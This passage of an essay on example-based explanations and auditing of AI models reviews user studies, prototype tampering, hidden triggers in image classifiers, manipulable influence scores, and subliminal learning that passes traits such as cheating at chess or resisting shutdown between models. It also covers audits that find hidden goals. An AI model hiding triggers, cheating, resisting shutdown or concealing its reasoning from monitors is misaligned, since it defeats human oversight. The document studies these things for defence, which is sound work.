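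The result makes sense. If the network misclassifies another digit as a 4, the nearest 4s in its training data are likely to be odd ones that resemble that digit, and these make the mistake look most reasonable. A typical 4 makes the mismatch easier to see.

But the typical examples are hardly neighbors of the new image, because the published formula compares each candidate only with the reference image. If the software ranks all the training images of a digit this way, every image that it reads as a 4 gets the same three examples. These help the reader identify the digit herself but don't explain why the network misread this image. Ford and Keane also had no group without examples, so their experiment shows which examples work better but not how much either kind helps.

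### Showing which parts match

An overseer may also need to know which parts of the images to look at. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built classifiers that find the 50 nearest training images and reorder them by how well five small patches match patches in the new image. The classifiers then choose a class by a vote among the 20 best matches. The display shows up to five images from the winning class, with boxes around the matching patches. These examples were used to make the decision, unlike those in the 2021 experiment.

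About 700 people judged the predictions, around 60 for each combination of display and image collection. On bird species, the boxes raised people's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% for one version of the classifier and from 64.1% to 67.6% for the other. The comparison is clean because both groups saw the same kind of neighbors from the same classifier and only the boxes differed. On everyday objects, the boxes made no significant difference, perhaps because people already knew which parts to compare.

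The researchers suspect that some of the benefit came from boxes on irrelevant parts of the image. A box on a patch of background shows that the classifier matched the wrong thing, which is a good reason to doubt its answer. A plain photograph of the same neighbor would not have shown this. The extra detail about the computation seems to have helped people here, although the typical Kannada digits helped without such detail.

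### How convincing pictures mislead

Kim and colleagues showed people an explanation for a single prediction and asked them to decide whether to believe the prediction. They tested two prototype networks on photographs of birds: ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. They also tested two heatmap methods. In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible species side by side and had to pick the right one. The researchers hid the species' names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

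| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one has already heard. With ProtoTree, people were about as likely to believe a wrong prediction as a right one.

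The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. GradCAM did poorly when people saw one explanation at a time but best when they could compare four. That advantage disappeared on photographs that the network misclassified, where people picked the right species only 26.4% of the time. The researchers did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs.

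*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE is unsuited to prototype methods because its display groups the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched. Many of these networks compare an image with prototypes from all classes and depend on the strength of the match. The objection is fair about how the networks compute, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after pilot studies, in which the full version of ProtoTree's explanation overwhelmed people. An overseer may be unable to use the complete explanation, and the simplified one leaves out numbers that could have helped her notice a problem. Participants' own similarity ratings also had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores, so the strength of a match would often have surprised them.

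Displays of neighbors often have a different flaw in that they show examples only from the predicted class. In the 2022 bird experiment, people with plain nearest neighbors rejected only 33.2% of the wrong predictions, while people with no explanation rejected 41.2%. The two groups judged different classifiers with different mistakes, so the gap may not be due to the neighbors alone. Still, the display was one-sided. If 8 of the 20 voting neighbors belonged to the predicted species and the other 12 were scattered among several others, the viewer would see 5 of the 8 and none of the 12. The screen did report the vote as a confidence score, in this case 40%, but people probably remember five matching photographs better than a number.

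Examples from one class aren't enough to identify an input's class, even when they look very similar to the input. If nearly every Caspian tern and nearly every elegant tern has a black cap, a row of black-capped Caspian terns doesn't help a viewer tell which of the two species a black-capped bird is. The viewer also needs to see how well the bird matches the alternatives.

### Neighbors from rival classes

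Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a simple remedy. They still showed five neighbors, but took one from each of the classifier's five most likely species, so viewers could judge whether a bird looked more like, say, a Caspian tern than like the other four. Thirty-three people judged predictions with five neighbors from the predicted species, and 27 others judged them with one neighbor from each of the five species.

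The contrasting neighbors raised the share of wrong predictions that people rejected from 22.3% to 49.3%. They also lowered the share of correct predictions that people accepted from 91.0% to 79.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%.

That improvement depends on half of the predictions being wrong. The software in this experiment was actually right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted and rejected at the same rates in ordinary use, 1,000 predictions would turn out as follows:

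| Examples shown | Errors caught, out of 114 | Right predictions rejected, out of 886 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept everything | 0 | 0 | 886 |
| Five from the predicted species | 25 | 80 | 831 |
| One from each of five species | 56 | 179 | 763 |

With the contrasting examples, people catch 31 more errors but raise 99 more false alarms. The examples are worth using if missing an error does more than about three times as much harm as doubting a right answer. That is easily true if a false alarm leads only to a second opinion and a missed error leaves a melanoma untreated, but less clearly true if each false alarm leads to surgery. By the same formula, contrasting examples increase the number of correct decisions only when the software is right less than about 71% of the time.

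Reweighting also changes the ranking in the 2022 bird experiment. At each classifier's real accuracy, people with plain neighbors would decide correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for people with no explanation and 81% for people with the better version of the matching boxes. Plain neighbors made people accept almost all of the classifier's answers, which works well when errors are rare. These projections assume that people don't become more trusting as errors get rarer. If they do, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

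One way to benefit from people's suspicion is to send them only the cases where the software is unsure, since errors are more common there. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen estimated the effect of letting their classifiers decide the confident cases and people the rest. On everyday objects, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the software alone, both for people with no explanation and for people with the better version of the boxes. On birds, the gain was 0.8 points with those boxes and 0.1 with no explanation, while plain neighbors reduced accuracy by 0.7. Dividing the work therefore mattered more than the examples on familiar objects, while on the unfamiliar birds, whether people helped depended on the examples, though the differences were small.

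Contrasting neighbors can also improve a classifier without a person's help. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and used it to compare each new bird with its neighbor from each of the ten most likely species. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8% to 88.6%, but made classification about seven times slower. The people in their experiment judged the improved system's predictions, so the software had already corrected some of the errors that such comparisons can reveal.

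### Clinicians with prototypes

Clinicians know their material better than the online participants knew birds, so examples might help them more. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a large improvement in clinicians' performance. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care units use it to detect seizures and related patterns that can injure the brain. The team, which included Rudin, trained a network to sort recordings into six categories by comparing them with 45 prototypes, each a real recording.

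Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. A random split determined which came first. Their average accuracy was 47% without assistance and 71% with it, and all eight did better with it.

We don't know how much of the improvement came from the prototypes, because the assisted screen showed a similar prototype alongside a bar chart of the network's probabilities for each category, and nobody classified the recordings with the bar chart alone. A clinician who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar might have improved just as much. In the survey afterwards, one participant wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought that the AI struggled most with finding comparable recordings. The researchers had also selected recordings on which experts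 largely agreed, so the benefit could be smaller on ambiguous ones.

Nicolson and colleagues measured the effect of explanations separately from the effect of predictions. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 images in each of three stages: alone, with a model's predictions, and with predictions plus explanations. The explanations compared parts of the scan with parts of training images. Predictions cut the average error by 7.8 days. Adding explanations cut it by a further 1.4 days, from 15.7 to 14.3, a difference that chance could easily produce. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

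Clinicians also varied widely around the average. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, but neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who they would be, so a hospital couldn't have decided in advance which staff should see the explanations.

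Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, following it when it was more accurate than they were and ignoring it when it was less accurate. This rate rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant change. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates but did not trust the model more or rely on it more. Some found the explanations confusing, and the researchers suspect that the explanations did not match how clinicians judge fetal age by eye. These clinicians had also not been trained to estimate age by eye.

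These results fit the earlier finding by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues that probabilities helped clinicians diagnose skin cancer more than similar images did. They also suggest that trials of software that retrieves similar cases for pathologists, dermatologists or radiologists need three groups of doctors, who get the prediction with the cases, the prediction alone, or neither. Comparing only the first and last groups would measure the combined value of the prediction and the cases, not what the cases add.

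Explanations do help in some clinical studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who did not. But the review also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring.

### What this implies for influential training documents

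The experiments above used pictures and brain recordings, and examples helped mainly by letting people judge similarity themselves, so the results may not carry over to lists of training documents that influenced a language model. A person can compare photos of two terns in seconds. But if the most influential documents for an arithmetic answer are pieces of code for similar problems, she can't tell by looking whether they are relevant and has to trust the influence scores.

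Documents that do resemble the answer carry the opposite risk. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and the display shows three training documents with the same wrong year. These documents may well have caused the mistake, so they could help a developer correct it. But a reader who only wants to know whether the year is right could easily take them as three independent confirmations, just as people took neighbors from the predicted species as confirmation of a wrong label.

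The remedy for birds could be adapted to documents. The software could also compute influence for the model's second choice of year and show the most influential documents for each year. The reader would then see that the training documents conflict and could check which are more reliable. To test whether this helps, researchers could ask four groups of people to judge a mix of right and wrong answers. One group would see only the answers, one would also see the documents that most influenced each answer, one would see documents from a keyword search, and one would see the most influential documents for both years. If people judge answers as well with the keyword search results as with the influential documents, influence scores add nothing for this purpose, even if they describe the model accurately.

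## What must an overseer trust, and can the examples be tampered with?

The participants in these studies had little reason to suspect the researchers of picking misleading examples. An overseer in a dispute often does, because the company that shows the examples also built the system, holds the data and wants a particular outcome. Suppose the lender explains its rejection by showing the applicant three past borrowers. To accept them as its real reason, she has to trust:

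1. **The data collection.** The records are genuine, and nobody has deleted borrowers who were closer to her and repaid.
2. **The similarity measure.** The lender had a defensible reason for how it weighs debt against years of employment, and did not adjust it to justify the rejection.
3. **The attribution method.** If the lender claims that the borrowers influenced its model through training, the method can actually detect such influence.
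4. **The computation.** The lender ran the stated calculation on the model that rejected her, not on some other version.
5. **The selection.** These three borrowers came first, and the lender didn't skip any awkward ones.

A neighbor vote requires the least trust, since anyone with the records and the distance formula can repeat the search. A prototype network's arithmetic is just as easy to repeat, but the pictures attached to it can still be useless to an overseer.

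### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek took ProtoViT networks that recognize 200 bird species and replaced their prototypes with patches from other photographs. One set of patches showed birds of 13 species that the networks had never learned, and the other showed cars. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs.

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
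|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Only the smallest network lost much accuracy. One of the others correctly identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

These explanations are faithful in a narrow sense, because the car patches do produce the scores. A prototype works if its embedding lies closer to some species than to others, and a headlight can meet that condition as well as an eye can. A picture of a wing beside a decision is therefore weak evidence that the network recognizes wings. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are equally arbitrary, because someone deliberately swapped in the car patches.

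The unfamiliar birds are more worrying than the cars, which anyone would notice. An auditor with the training photographs could catch both by checking that every displayed patch comes from those photographs and has the embedding the network uses. But this check would not reveal whether a developer had picked the most flattering of many genuine patches.

Baniecki and Biecek also showed that a prototype display can hide the cause of a decision. They built a version of PIP-Net in which a small mark on the image reversed the diagnosis of a skin lesion in 97.3% of cases, while accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 87.6%. The display could show plausible evidence for the false diagnosis without highlighting the mark. Reviewing all the prototypes beforehand would not help either, because the photographs that illustrate them don't contain the mark.

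Where security matters, they suggest concept bottleneck models, which first score concepts that people have named and labeled, and then decide from those scores. These models have no prototype pictures to swap, and a doctor can compare a named concept with the image. The advice is tentative, because they knew of no research on hidden triggers in such models. A labeled concept can also carry other information, like the "sports" concept that encodes gender. They also suggest building tools that let people correct prototypes, aligning prototypes more closely with parts of objects, and training on larger standard datasets, which would allow the usual robustness tests.

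### Choosing a method to fit the claim

Influence scores can be tampered with too. Using simple models, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) found in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that whoever trains a model can alter its influence scores with little visible loss of accuracy.

A company that can choose the attribution method may be able to get the list of examples it wants without altering anything. Suppose a newspaper claims that its articles shaped a chatbot's answers, and the developer wants a list of influential documents that omits them. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods, of which four were based on gradients, three on the model's internal states, two on text embeddings and three on shared words. They found little agreement between methods of different types. If each method independently had a 5% chance of omitting the articles by luck, the chance that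 at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Methods of the same type tend to agree, so it may be fairer to count four independent attempts, which still gives 19%.

Developers have more freedom than this, because most methods have settings. A developer can rank documents by the size of their influence or only by how much they helped, and can choose the damping constant or the number of tokens to count. Every published number would be correct whichever settings the developer chose. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could use comparisons like theirs to find a method that supports a claim after other methods have failed to. The pattern of disagreement between methods was stable across seven models, so such a person could guess in advance which type of method to avoid.

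Showing the results of several methods side by side makes this harder, especially if the developer has to name the methods and settings before seeing any results. But the overseer may then get four different lists and be unable to tell which is right. Even if the lists agree, that doesn't prove they are right. When Schoenegger and Roth read the examples that different methods grouped together, part of the agreement seemed to come from instruction templates that recur throughout the training data. Retraining the model without the newspaper's articles would give better evidence than comparing lists from any number of methods.

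### Harmful data that looks harmless

Even when the list of examples is accurate, an overseer can miss a problem if the examples themselves look harmless.

The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model passes a trait to another model through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models as follows:

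1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal, for example wolves, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on these answers. The student never sees the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

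Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, that rose to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). When both training and testing instead used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

More consequential traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheats at computer chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat. The student's training data also included the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative numbers, which an ordinary dataset wouldn't contain. Text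 alone was enough in another test, where students were trained on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that had been trained to count letters. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a teacher model passed its preference for dolphins to a student through faithful paraphrases of other texts. The student's preference rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

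The condition is that teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a test of three animal preferences between a Qwen and an OLMo model, in both directions, and none of them passed on. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why the content of the data matters so little. A simple version takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ the teacher's, and let J describe how the outputs on some text change with the parameters. For small δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. One small training step toward those outputs, with squared error and step size η, moves the student by ηJᵀJδ. The part of this movement that points toward the teacher is proportional to

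δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument would fail if the two models started from different parameters, because the same parameter can have a different function in each. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the teacher's traits the student picks up.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters instead of small adapters. Dubiński's team also trained adapters, so its results don't contradict this. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when tested without the training prompt.

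Suppose an overseer asks why the student likes wolves, and a perfect attribution method returns the ten most influential training examples. She sees ten rows of numbers with no mention of wolves, and deleting those rows from the 10,000 would probably change very little. She needs to know which model wrote the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests recording where training data came from and testing the model that generated it. If influence scores were added up by source, the wolf-loving teacher would stand out even though none of its individual rows does.

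### Ordinary text with unexpected effects

Training data can have hidden effects even without a teacher model that shares the student's starting point. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small question-and-answer datasets, each of which makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers found the datasets using one small Qwen model, but 72% of them also affected all five other models tested, including two from the Llama family.

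Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of these datasets and predicted which behavior each would cause. They were right 63% of the time; random guessing would score 50%, because many datasets cause several behaviors. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, which suggests that automated screening could help. However, 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. Only 57% of the language model's answers named the behavior the dataset was built to cause.

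The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. But the problem also occurs outside constructed datasets. They cite business-skills data that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that individual training examples are not a reliable guide to what a model learns from them together. An overseer therefore can't rely on reading the top ten examples one by one.

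Some researchers therefore look for hidden traits in the model's parameters. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then compare how each dataset moved the parameters. They assume that the teacher's trait appears about equally in every dataset, while useful skills vary from task to task. Suppose four datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait, and by 1, 5, 5 and 9 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is five times as large for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.005 = 200 for the trait and 5/8 ≈ 0.6 for the skill, so the trait now has the much larger value. They then exaggerate the direction they have found and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers about other subjects.

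This method works even if the auditor doesn't know the trait in advance, but it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and the calculation returns a direction even when no trait exists. The tests covered only animal preferences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the gradients of such data also carry a trace of the trait, which may help auditors. However, Hadley and Gultepe knew what trace to look for, which an auditor usually would not.

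### Fixing the data and repeating the calculation

The lender can partly safeguard the data collection, the first item on the applicant's list, with fairly little computation. Before any dispute arises, it can sign and publish a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If it arranges the hashes of individual records in a tree, it can later prove that one record belongs to the collection without revealing the others. For a billion records, the proof takes about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

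A signature proves only that the collection has not changed since it was signed, so even the wolf-loving teacher's numbers could carry a valid one. The collection could still have been incomplete or misleading from the start, or the lender could have trained its model on other data.

An overseer can check more of the list by recomputing the results independently. This takes little computation for neighbor votes and prototype networks. Repeating an influence calculation takes far more, and it only confirms that the developer ran the method correctly, because an inaccurate method would give the overseer the same wrong answer.

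Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, ask whether someone with much less computing power than the developer can check the scores against actual retraining. Their scores aᵢ should predict the model's output after training on any random part of the data:

f(x) ≈ Σ aᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if example i is included and −1 if it is not.

Measuring how well the scores predict is not enough. Suppose a developer pays contributors in proportion to their scores and halves every score to save money. The auditor might measure an average squared error of 0.22 and accept it, not knowing that honest scores would have given 0.022. She needs to know how close the scores come to the best possible ones, which the protocol estimates as follows:

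1. The auditor sends the developer a list of random subsets of the data, with the random seeds to use in training. She secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with its scores.
3. The auditor repeats the marked training runs and stops if any result differs.
4. From the returned models, she estimates both the error of the developer's scores and the lowest error that any scores could achieve. She accepts the scores if the gap is at most ε.

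Secret checks work well against large-scale cheating. If the developer fakes 5% of the models and the auditor repeats 60 chosen at random, she has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing every fake. The number of runs she needs grows with 1/ε² but not with the size of the dataset.

The guarantee applies to the scores as a whole, which seriously limits its use for checking a single example. If each subset includes every example with probability one half, changing one score by c adds only c² to the error. If the output runs from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a developer could report a score of zero for an example whose true score is 0.1, even though including that example shifts the output by a tenth of its full range. To catch this for scores of 0.01, the auditor would need an ε of 0.0001, which requires 10,000 times as many training runs.

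"Little compute" is also relative, because each check requires a full training run, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The auditor and developer must agree on a fixed training set, and the auditor needs access to it to retrain. An honest developer who relies on influence functions could fail the test, because these estimates may be far from the best possible scores, as Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge.

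### Who gets access

Most of these safeguards depend on outsiders seeing the training data, and developers have strong reasons to refuse. Their choice of data is a competitive advantage. Publishing it could expose them to lawsuits over how they collected it, and some of it is private or under license. Attribution tools raise similar problems, because a tool that finds copyrighted text behind an answer helps the copyright holder. Developers can still benefit from using these tools internally to trace false statements or select better training data, so we should expect the tools to improve faster than outsiders' access to them.

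A developer could compromise by letting outsiders query only some of the training data, or by naming the source of each influential example without showing its text. Partial access brings back the problem of selection, because the developer decides which data to open. Naming only the sources withholds less useful information than it seems to. If an example is a row of numbers, an auditor who can check the label would learn more from "generated by this model on this date" than from the numbers.

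## What do examples show that mechanistic interpretability does not, and the reverse?

An auditor who can't see the training data may still get the model's parameters. With those she can run the model and record its activity at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers start from such records and try to identify the internal features and steps that produced an output. Examples instead show where a behavior came from or what it resembles.

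Suppose a chatbot recommends 2.2 times the right dose of a drug. An influence method might return several forum posts that recommend overdoses. A mechanistic method might find that the model multiplied the dose per kilogram by the patient's weight in pounds. Both explanations could be correct, because the posts may have confused the two units and taught the model to do the same. The developer could use the posts to clean the training data, and the faulty step to predict which other questions the model will get wrong.

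### Features, probes and circuits

Single neurons, the individual units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions in a layer's activity. If a is the list of numbers that a layer produces, a direction v is another list of the same length, and the dot product v · a measures how strongly the activity points that way. A probe is a direction fitted to labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, so the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that PRISM's developers used for comparison, needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds the activity from a few of them at a time:

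a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Each direction is a feature, and its z is how active that feature is. Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer activate features in later layers, and how those features in turn affect the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar question about Oakland. The answer changed to Sacramento, so the model had used an intermediate Texas step, although it also had a more direct shortcut to the answer.

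Training documents could hardly have settled whether the model combined two facts or had memorized the whole statement, because texts about Dallas, Texas and Austin would probably be influential in either case.

However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. They also trace a replacement model, whose 30 million features only approximately reproduce the original's activity. "Error nodes", which nobody can interpret, make up the difference on each prompt. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another therefore applies here too, though the researchers partly answered it by running the Sacramento test on the original model. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

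### Random directions that score almost as well

A more basic problem with sparse autoencoders is that a good score doesn't show they have found the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested this on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent. This should worry an overseer, because a dangerous behavior may depend on a feature that is rarely active.

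They then trained ordinary autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared them with partly random versions. In one version, the directions were random and stayed fixed. In another, random numbers determined which inputs activate each feature. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
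|---|---|---|
| Variation in activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well short descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions can move until their cosine similarity with the starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 combines 0.8 of its random start with a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual measures can't show that features are meaningful, and the evidence supports that. A successful edit can't show it either, because the partly random versions edited the model just as well. An edit shows that a direction affects the output, but the model's own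 computation may be divided up differently.

Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks or learned different features when trained from different random starts. Leading laboratories have since changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring the results.

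Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write out and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading its text is a less reliable check. Lindsey also mentions investigations of real incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision. These questions are closer to an overseer's than the question of how the whole network works.

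### Features get their names from examples

Mechanistic interpretability also depends on examples. To name a feature, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Lindsey and colleagues took these passages from public datasets, so the passages show when a feature is active but not which training data created it.

Names chosen this way can be wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 strongly suggested that it detected song titles. In another, which contained 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences suggested a different meaning, unrelated to song titles. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have found its pattern convincing. The survey *Interpretability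 in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the neurons in this study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, where x is high for song titles and y is high for weather reports. A dataset of music reviews varies mostly in x, so the ten sentences that activate the neuron most are all song titles, while in a dataset of local news, which varies mostly in y, they are all weather reports. Each list looks coherent because sentences in the same region of the model's internal space tend to be alike, but neither gives the neuron's full meaning. The survey describes evidence for one part of this explanation, that datasets differ in the model's internal space. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activity which dataset a sentence came from.

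Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Checking a neuron's effect on the output also helps, because the top passages don't show it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) choose neurons by both their top passages and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

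### How the two approaches compare

No explanation from either approach is more faithful than a nearest-neighbor vote, which anyone can recount. For ordinary language models, though, mechanistic methods have an advantage because researchers can change a feature in the model that gave the answer and see the result at once. Testing the effect of a training example means retraining, which takes far more computation and produces a different model. But only retraining can show that the data caused a behavior. The Sacramento test, for example, showed that Claude used a Texas step, but not how it learned where Dallas is.

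Controlled experiments have tested examples as explanations for ordinary users, with modest and uneven benefits. Mechanistic tools mostly serve specialists. Lindsey and colleagues found that their raw circuit diagrams were not particularly useful without an interactive display, which takes time to learn. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 auditing contest that allows a more direct comparison. Teams had to find a goal that researchers had trained into a model, and the team that could only send the model ordinary queries failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analyzing the training data and sparse autoencoder features was most effective. According to the roundup, the researchers had written documents to teach the goal, which made its origin easier to find than it would be in a real model.

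*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) makes perhaps the strongest case for looking inside a model. The method trains two language models together. One describes a model's internal activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. On a test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with other tools and could succeed without access to that model's training data.

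An outsider could therefore learn a lot without the access that developers most often refuse. However, the training rewards text that lets the second model reconstruct the activity accurately, whether or not the text describes it accurately. A good reconstruction proves that the text carries information about the activity, but a human reader may interpret the text differently from how the second model uses it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

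Tampering is harder if the developer publishes the parameters, because outsiders can then choose their own tools and questions. Internal methods can also expose problems that are not visible in the data, as with subliminal learning, and test a developer's promises. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. If the developer does the analysis, selection is again a problem, because the developer decides which prompts to publish and how to group and name the features. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications are subjective. Examples are better evidence in a dispute about facts, because a signed record can prove that a document was in the collection, while the two sides can always argue about what a feature means.

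Influence methods need a lot of computation to score a large training set. Mechanistic methods need computation to build the tools, but then mainly human time to answer each question. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train an autoencoder for a single layer of a small model. Circuit tracing takes a trained analyst one to two hours per prompt, or longer with follow-up tests. At an hour and a half each, tracing 10,000 contested answers would occupy about eight analysts for a year, and they might get satisfying results for only a quarter of the answers.

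### Tracing a trait to the data that taught it

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by asking which training examples strengthened an internal feature. Matlin and colleagues distinguish the question of which data contributed to a behavior from the question of how the data shaped the model's computation, and say each needs its own evidence. Two methods from 2026 are meant to connect these questions.

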